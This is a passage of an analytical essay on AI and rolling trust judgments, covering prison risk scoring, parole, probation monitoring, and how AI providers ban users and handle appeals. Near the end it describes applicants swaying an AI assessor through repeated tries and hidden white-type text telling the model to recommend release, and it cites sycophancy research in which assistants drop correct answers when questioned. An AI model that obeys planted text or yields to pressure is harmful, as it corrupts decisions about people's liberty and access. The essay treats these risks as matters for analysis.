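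The department expects the new system to predict violence about 30% better. Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement gives no method for that figure, so it could mean several things. If the old system had an AUC of 0.65, raising the AUC by 30% would give 0.845, which would be remarkable. Closing 30% of the gap to a perfect score would give 0.755. Adding 30% to the old system's advantage over guessing would give 0.695, a modest gain. Daily Press gives the 30% as a target for reducing the risk of violence, which is different from improving predictions because a better forecast prevents violence only if staff act on it.

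It is also unclear whether the system uses AI. Recidiviz, the nonprofit that helped to develop it, says its wider software uses AI, but Michigan's announcement refers only to "evidence-based and historical data". Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification*, a general product page, describes software that applies a state's existing rules, prompts a review when someone's behaviour changes and fills in the paperwork once a member of staff approves. The software also records every override, so managers can see where staff repeatedly disagree with the score. If Michigan's version works like this, it is closer to an automated PATTERN than to a chatbot. The announcement does not specify which facts go into the score, whether staff can overrule it or how the department will check for bias.

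The state says it will see how well the tool performs before using it more widely. That will be hard to judge, because if staff move a man to a stricter level and he then stays out of fights, the state won't know whether the move worked or the warning was wrong. Comparing the new tool's ratings with the old ones for men whose level did not change would help a little, but assigning some prisons to the new system at random would help more.

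### Bad news travels faster

Updating a score more often does not create more evidence about the person. Suppose that men who will reoffend get an average of 0.5 incident reports a year in prison, other men get 0.25, and one man has a 50% chance of reoffending. Because the first group gets reports twice as often, one report doubles his odds of reoffending and raises his estimated risk to 67%. A week without a report instead lowers it from 50% to 49.9%.

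In general, a clean period of *t* years multiplies the odds by e^(−0.25t). To cancel out one report, this has to equal a half, which takes

ln 2 / 0.25 = 2.8 years.

A man can therefore lose in one night what it takes him nearly three years to regain, even though the calculation is fair. If officials review scores every six months, they might not act on the report until the next review, by which time they may know that it was a misunderstanding, whereas a live score lets them move him the next morning. A live score also registers good news quickly when it is a single event, such as a finished course or the discovery that a gang label is out of date. But most of the evidence in a prisoner's favour is time without incident, which builds up slowly however often the computer checks.

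A move to a stricter level can also make it harder for a person to lower their score. Michigan offers violence prevention courses at all four of its general levels, but people at lower levels may have a wider choice, including vocational training and higher education. If a live score moves a man to a stricter level after one report, he may lose a course that would have helped lower his score.

### What AI does in Britain's early releases

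A new early-release scheme began in England and Wales on 1 October 2026, when prisons were 98% full. Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026) reports that about 700 people left on the first day and about 4,500 are due to leave early by June 2027. The title of The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) could suggest that software is choosing who leaves.

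The law determines which prisoners are released early. Those who are eligible leave after a third of their sentence, instead of the 40% or 50% they would previously have served. Ministers decided who was eligible, and according to Neilson's *Early release and the progression model*, over the summer they narrowed the rules and postponed the start by a month. None of the uses of AI in the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* involves choosing prisoners for release.

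AI helps with paperwork, mainly to stop prisons from releasing people by mistake. Mistaken releases rose from 115 to 262 in the year to March 2025. Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMP WANDSWORTH TO TRIAL AI TO STOP EARLY RELEASE ERRORS* (2025) reports that unions and governors blamed complicated early-release schemes and paper records that got lost between courts and prisons. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Releases in error* (2026), new AI tools extract key facts from court documents so that they reach the right prison, and link records to identify people who use several names. A separate service calculates release dates, which is mostly arithmetic, and covers 98.5% of sentence types.

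Mistaken releases fell to 179 in the following year, but AI can't explain much of the drop. The UK government's *Prisons and probation* dates the strengthened safeguards to April 2026, after that year had ended, though some prisons had tested the tools earlier. Hourly checks for changes in Crown Court cases are cheaper and have a clearer record, having prevented ten mistaken releases in their first month.

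Handling release dates and warrants is an easier job for AI than assessing risk, because every prisoner has a correct release date that staff can look up. Sending a warrant to the wrong prison is also clearly an error rather than a matter of judgment.

AI comes closer to judging people elsewhere in the British system. Since 2019, all prisons have had a tool that uses age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. Staff use it to decide whom to support or watch, much as Michigan hopes to do. Another tool, Justice Transcribe, summarised more than 1.5 million probation meetings between October 2025 and September 2026. It doesn't score anyone, but its summaries go into case records, and a probation officer who later assesses the person's risk may rely on them. If a summary changes "I thought about seeing him" to "I saw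 him", an officer who does not check it could wrongly conclude that the person broke a rule.

McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) list risk assessment, compliance monitoring and early warnings of reoffending among the proposed uses of AI in probation. One pilot already comes close to monitoring compliance and giving early warnings. People on probation record short videos of themselves and answer questions about their behaviour, and AI confirms who they are. The UK government announced that a concerning answer or an attempt to cheat the identity check would trigger an instant red alert to the probation service.

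Frequent checks can add up to a lot of false alarms. Suppose someone checks in once a week and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alert. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. In practice the errors would probably fall more heavily on some people, such as those with a poor phone camera, who would get several alerts while most people got none. The consequences for them depend on whether an officer looks at the video before doing anything else. Too little checking is also dangerous. Martin Jones, the chief inspector of probation, warned just before the early releases began that electronic tagging had not kept pace and could create "a false sense of assurance".

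### What people who had been through parole wanted

Almost all of these systems serve the institution. For *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people who had been through the parole process what they would want technology to do. One co-author spent more than 25 years in California prisons and had two parole hearings. The researchers used a postal survey with ten open questions instead of interviews so that people could take their time over painful memories and skip any question.

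The respondents wanted help getting through a hearing, rather than a better risk score or tools to dismantle the prison system. Some said commissioners had fixed ideas about how a reformed person talks and behaves, and could see applicants as manipulative if they didn't fit those ideas, or as unreformed if they fitted the commissioners' stereotype of a prisoner. Respondents imagined tools that would explain commissioners' psychological terms in language closer to the respondents' own culture, and record the good they had done in prison. They also wanted to reduce the work for their families, who often do much of what is needed to prepare for parole and meet its conditions.

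Savage and colleagues suggest building such tools for families first, perhaps as a browser add-on, because anything used inside a prison needs the prison's approval. Their small sample came through organisations that help people after release. People still in prison after five refusals might have asked for something else, such as a way to find out what the board had got wrong.

The requests would affect the evidence in different ways. A good record of courses, jobs and years without trouble gives a board facts it can check. Help with the commissioners' vocabulary is fair to people who have changed but can't explain it in the expected words, though it is just as useful to people who haven't changed. If every applicant can use a language model to write a polished account of his remorse, the account will no longer help a commissioner, or another model assessing it, tell whether he has changed.

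## How should an AI system decide when to trust a person again?

Companies that run AI models already decide which users to block and which to let back in. Losing a chatbot account is minor compared with being denied parole, but a blocked user can lose years of notes or a tool they need for work. Both decisions are *rolling trust judgments*, which are decisions about a person's freedom or access that can be revised as new evidence arrives.

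### Appeals without parole

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes three levels of action on its help site. A warning leaves the account open, a temporary safety suspension limits access, and a closure is permanent. Users can ask for a review at each level, although a review doesn't guarantee that a closed account will reopen. For suspected violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag a conversation and trained staff who then read it in context. If the staff find a bannable offence, the company aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

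Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets banned users log in to fill out an appeal form. It gives no deadline for a reply and no criteria for letting people back, but it has published totals for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
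| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

Appeals stayed at about 3.5% of bans, but their success rate more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more generous, and the totals don't show which. They also don't show how many of the other 11 million bans were wrong. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of them would be mistakes. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many banned accounts are probably fake.

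Both companies invite appeals from people who think the company made a mistake. Someone who did break the rules has no such grounds for appeal, even if months later they would not do it again. These providers have something like appeal courts, and OpenAI's temporary suspensions resemble short fixed sentences, but neither company describes anything like a parole board, which would consider whether that person can now be trusted.

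Individual appeals can have very different outcomes. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese report on sudden ChatGPT bans, describes a subscriber whose account OpenAI closed because of a supposed link to an account it had closed earlier. The subscriber denied having any other account and appealed, but OpenAI refused about an hour later. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), after 11 days OpenAI apologised to a security researcher banned for "Cyber Abuse" and restored the account, adding that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

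### Identity checks and cruelty to models

Some restrictions are easier to lift because the person knows what to do. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may have to show a government photo ID, and sometimes take a live selfie, before they can use certain capabilities. A user who fails can try again several times and then contact the company.

This works only if the check itself works. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, Seamus (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused his Claude account because it took him for a child. He said the age check never recognised his face, and that the link and his chance to appeal would expire after 28 days. This is only one user's account, but a check that some people can't pass could easily turn a pause into a permanent ban. Passing the check proves who someone is, but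 doesn't show how they will behave.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules on abusive behaviour toward its models, effective 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the ban as covering "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The ban applies only to extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, so it excludes ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

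The main penalty is that Claude ends the conversation. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the new wording doesn't mention banning users, although Anthropic says elsewhere that it may suspend or terminate access for any policy violation. After Claude ends a chat, the user can start another one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, 2026), so the user can be trusted again within seconds.

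Letting a person start a new chat after Claude ends one makes sense under the threshold rule for detention, because a mistake does little harm when Claude can also end the next chat. How much harm it does depends on whether a model can be harmed at all, and Anthropic says it is uncertain about that.

### A reasonable period

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to a right to return. It requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a "reasonable period". The platform must consider how much of the person's content was illegal, how serious it was and, where possible, what the person intended. It must also explain in its terms and conditions how it decides the length of a suspension.

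A user has at least six months to file a free complaint about a suspension or closure, and the platform can't use automation alone to decide it. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

These rules probably don't cover most chatbot bans. They apply to services that spread users' content to the public, which private conversations with a model generally don't do. Anthropic treats only certain features of Claude.ai as covered by the act, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a mix of automated detection, user reports and action against accounts for those features. The reasonable-period requirement also applies only to illegal content, so it doesn't stop a company from permanently closing an account for breaking the company's own terms.

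### How distrust locks in

Suppose a reviewer, human or AI, frees people only if their estimated risk of reoffending is below 30%. The reviewer believes that 40% of a certain group would reoffend, but the true rate is 20%. The reviewer therefore frees nobody in the group and, because of selective labels, never sees how they would have behaved if freed. The estimate stays at 40%, so the reviewer denies them release at every later review.

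The opposite mistake, underestimating the risk, corrects itself. If the reviewer believed the risk was 20% when it was really 40%, people would go free, many would reoffend, and the estimate would rise. So a system that learns only from the people it trusts will tend to correct misplaced trust but not misplaced distrust.

How much evidence it would take to change the reviewer's mind depends on how firmly the reviewer holds the belief. Suppose it is worth 20 observations, as if the reviewer had once seen 20 people released and 8 of them fail. If 100 people from the group now go free on trial and 20 fail, the new estimate is

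(8 + 20) / (20 + 100) = 23%.

That is below 30%, so the reviewer starts releasing people from the group. A smaller trial might have been enough. With *n* releases failing at the true rate of 20%, and a belief worth *w* observations, the estimate is

(0.4w + 0.2n) / (w + n),

which falls below 30% once *n* is greater than *w*. So 21 releases would do if exactly the expected share failed. But small trials depend heavily on luck, as the table shows.

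| Trial releases | Most failures that still bring the estimate below 30% | Chance of this if the true rate is 20% | Chance of this if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 62% | 3% |
| 50 | 12 | 81% | 1% |
| 100 | 27 | 97% | Under 1% |

Distrust can also become permanent without any initial prejudice. A reviewer might start with an estimate of 25%, again worth 20 observations, for a group whose true rate is 20%. Two failures among the first three releases raise the estimate to at least 30.4%, and the reviewer stops releasing people from that group. Bad luck alone ends releases this early for about one such group in ten, and ends them later for others. The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that a shop experimenting with prices can similarly settle on the wrong price for good, even if it behaves perfectly rationally, because after a few bad days it stops trying the right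 one.

### Reopening the door

One remedy is *graded release*, which restores freedom or access in stages. A provider could give a banned user ordinary chat first, and sensitive cybersecurity tools months later. But good conduct under restriction, like a clean record in prison, is weaker evidence of how someone will behave once the restriction is lifted. A man who used Claude to break into computers may spend a year asking it only about recipes, whether or not he has given up hacking. Each stage therefore has to include some of the risk it is meant to test, because otherwise passing it isn't evidence that he can be trusted with more access.

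An AI system can also let old evidence expire. OpenAI does this with safety summaries, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short notes about earlier warning signs. A model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but doesn't say how long. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and an expiry date also limits the damage from those errors.

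Expiry offers only limited help to the locked-out group. If half of the reviewer's 20 observations expire, leaving 10 with 4 failures, the estimate is still 40%. The reviewer would need just over 10 trial releases to change it, instead of just over 20, but would still have to release someone first.

Letting old evidence expire can make release possible again by itself only if the reviewer replaces that evidence with something more favourable, such as the average for everyone. If that average is 25% and replaces three-quarters of the old observations, the estimate drops to 29%. But the estimate also drops to 29% for a group whose true rate is 40%, so this method discards real warnings too.

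Fixed review dates stop officials from putting off a decision, but a review with no new evidence will usually reach the same result as the last one. Reviews also take staff time. Spending five minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in six months would keep about 1,000 people busy full time, while reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would take fewer than 40. This is a strong practical argument for waiting until someone asks, but waiting leaves out anyone who doesn't know how to appeal or has given up.

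One way to audit refusals is to have a second reviewer reread some of the files. This catches clerical mistakes, such as a missing course or mixed-up accounts. It won't catch the mistaken 40% figure, because a second reviewer who also believes it will agree with the first. Only outcomes can correct that figure, so the audit must also include releasing some people the reviewer would have refused.

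Some outcomes can be measured without any new releases. Anthropic could report how many of the 42,000 accounts it restored have since broken the rules again. Those users are not typical, since reviewers had already found something in their favour, but a low figure would suggest that the company could safely restore a few more. The New York study similarly followed men who left prison after the parole board had refused them.

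### Experimenting on the public

Releasing people to see what happens is an experiment that could hurt people who haven't agreed to take part. A medical trial needs its patients' consent, but nobody can ask the future victims of 100 trial releases for theirs. Each of the 20 crimes in the example would happen to a particular person, and an official could hardly justify one of them by saying that it had improved the estimate.

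The objection is serious, but refusing to experiment also harms people who never consented. If a reviewer releases nobody, the 80 people in every 100 who would have stayed out of trouble remain in custody. They are harmed again each time the reviewer refuses them, whereas an experiment can end.

The threshold rule can be used to roughly estimate the harm or benefit of the trial. A threshold of 30% means that holding 100 people does as much harm as about 30 crimes, assuming detention prevents all the crimes they would commit. If the true rate is 40%, releasing 100 people does more harm than detaining them, by the equivalent of ten crimes. If the true rate is 20%, releasing them does less harm by the same amount, as does releasing each later group of 100. The reviewer should take the possibility of a lower rate seriously, because a 40% estimate with the weight of only 20 observations implies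 an 18% chance that the true rate is below 30%.

Officials can reduce the harm from trial releases by starting with people just above the threshold, where releasing and holding do about equal harm, and by releasing them in small batches, stopping if too many fail. But some harms are too serious to risk in a trial, however it is designed. An AI provider can reasonably let a banned spammer try again because spam does limited damage, but it can't reasonably test whether someone has given up planning a massacre by giving him the means to carry it out. This makes OpenAI's policy of zero tolerance for violence easier to defend.

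Someone who rejects detention for predicted acts, as Antony Duff does, would disagree. If the state had no right to hold these people because of a prediction, it owes them release. On this view, the objection to experimenting applies only where the restriction was legitimate.

### One model, one mistake

The discussion so far applies to both human and machine reviewers. AI changes the problem when many institutions rely on the same model, a situation researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*.

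Suppose five companies each wrongly refuse 10% of trustworthy applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse a given trustworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use one model and give it the same file, the chance is one in ten. Each company's error rate is still 10%, so none of them would notice anything wrong.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that sharing a more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions overall. In their model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates. An algorithm may rank the candidates more accurately than either firm does, so each firm prefers to use it, but together the firms can make worse hires than if each had relied on its own judgment.

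In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues tested the effects of sharing data or a base model. Systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. When systems shared only a base model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Five agencies that use one language model with different instructions may therefore disagree more often than the simple calculation suggests.

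People's mistakes aren't independent either. Parole commissioners read the same file and often the same risk score, and a man who makes a bad impression on one may do so on all of them. A shared model also has an advantage, because fixing an error once fixes it everywhere.

Somebody has to find the error first, though, and that is harder when every court uses the same model. Researchers could test New York's bail judges only because some were more lenient than others. If every court followed one model with one threshold, no court would release the people who scored above it, and the mistaken 40% would persist everywhere. Keeping several different models, as in the Catalan proposal to use a prisoner's lowest score out of 78, helps researchers find errors and also helps with fairness.

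A ban from one AI provider is less serious for now, because the person can usually go to another. That would change if providers shared lists of banned users or used the same model to review appeals.

### Arguing with the judge

An applicant's arguments can change a language model's assessment but not a points score. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found that AI assistants often gave up a correct answer when the user merely questioned it. Companies have replaced the models in that study, but an applicant's own words can sway any system that reads them, as they can sway commissioners.

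Applicants can make more attempts to persuade a model than a parole board. A prisoner may wait years between parole hearings, so he can't test different appeals on the commissioners. If he or his lawyer can use the same model that will assess him, they can try one letter after another until one works. If a weak case has a 2% chance of approval each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 letters succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

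A file can also contain text aimed at the model, such as a sentence hidden in white type telling it to recommend release. Institutions can screen for such text, limit the number of attempts and base the decision on facts that someone has checked. But each of these safeguards makes the model more like a form, and language models were used because forms leave too much out.

The cruelty rule raises a different problem, because Claude is both the judge and the supposed victim. That seems fine when Claude can only leave the conversation, as a shop assistant might walk away from an abusive customer. It would be much harder to accept if Claude's view of its own treatment decided whether the person lost an account. Anthropic's Safeguards team handles appeals against bans, which at least separates the two roles.

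### Should AI hold this authority?

The case for letting AI make these decisions rests largely on how badly people make them. Harris County's magistrates often disagreed about similar bail cases, and most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the tool they overrode. A fixed version of a model, set up to give repeatable answers, would treat identical files the same way at any time, and it would not have to seek re-election as some judges do.

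An AI system would also be easier to examine than a parole board. Unlike a commissioner, a model can decide the same case again without the information that the applicant is Black, or decide 10,000 old cases in a few days.

This is a good argument for models that someone audits. A company that updates its model every few months and won't let outsiders run it has given up most of these advantages, and the applicant is no better off than Eric Loomis was with COMPAS. Consistency is also worth little when the model is wrong, because a model that never changes can consistently refuse everyone in a group.

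Opponents argue that an AI should never hold this authority, however accurate it becomes, partly for the sake of the person being judged. Keeping someone in prison is an accusation as well as a prediction, and it seems reasonable for him to expect an answer from someone who can be ashamed of getting it wrong, lose their job over it or change their mind when they meet him. Parole boards often fail to provide this, but a bad board can be replaced by a better one. On this view, improving a model would not make it an appropriate judge.

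The other main reason is that letting an AI system make these decisions would concentrate power. Thousands of judges and commissioners are hard to control at once because some will refuse. Even after ICE stopped its detention tool from recommending release, officers could still release people. If the tool had made the decisions itself, a single edit could have detained everyone, with no officer to object. This concern grows as models improve, because people will hand more decisions to a model that is usually right.

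The argument from power is strongest for prisons and weakest for chatbots. Few people would insist on a human hearing before software blocks an account that is sending spam. Even there, the EU bars platforms from settling complaints by automated means alone, which suggests that an AI could approve people on its own while every refusal that matters goes to a person. Louisiana does the reverse, since its risk score can block parole but only the board can grant it.

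Letting the model approve but not refuse would have humans review the refusals, where mistakes otherwise leave no record. But nobody would check the approvals, so some people would be hurt by someone a human might have stopped. It also works only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree. A reviewer with 400 refusals a day has little more than a minute for each, and will mostly confirm the model's decisions.
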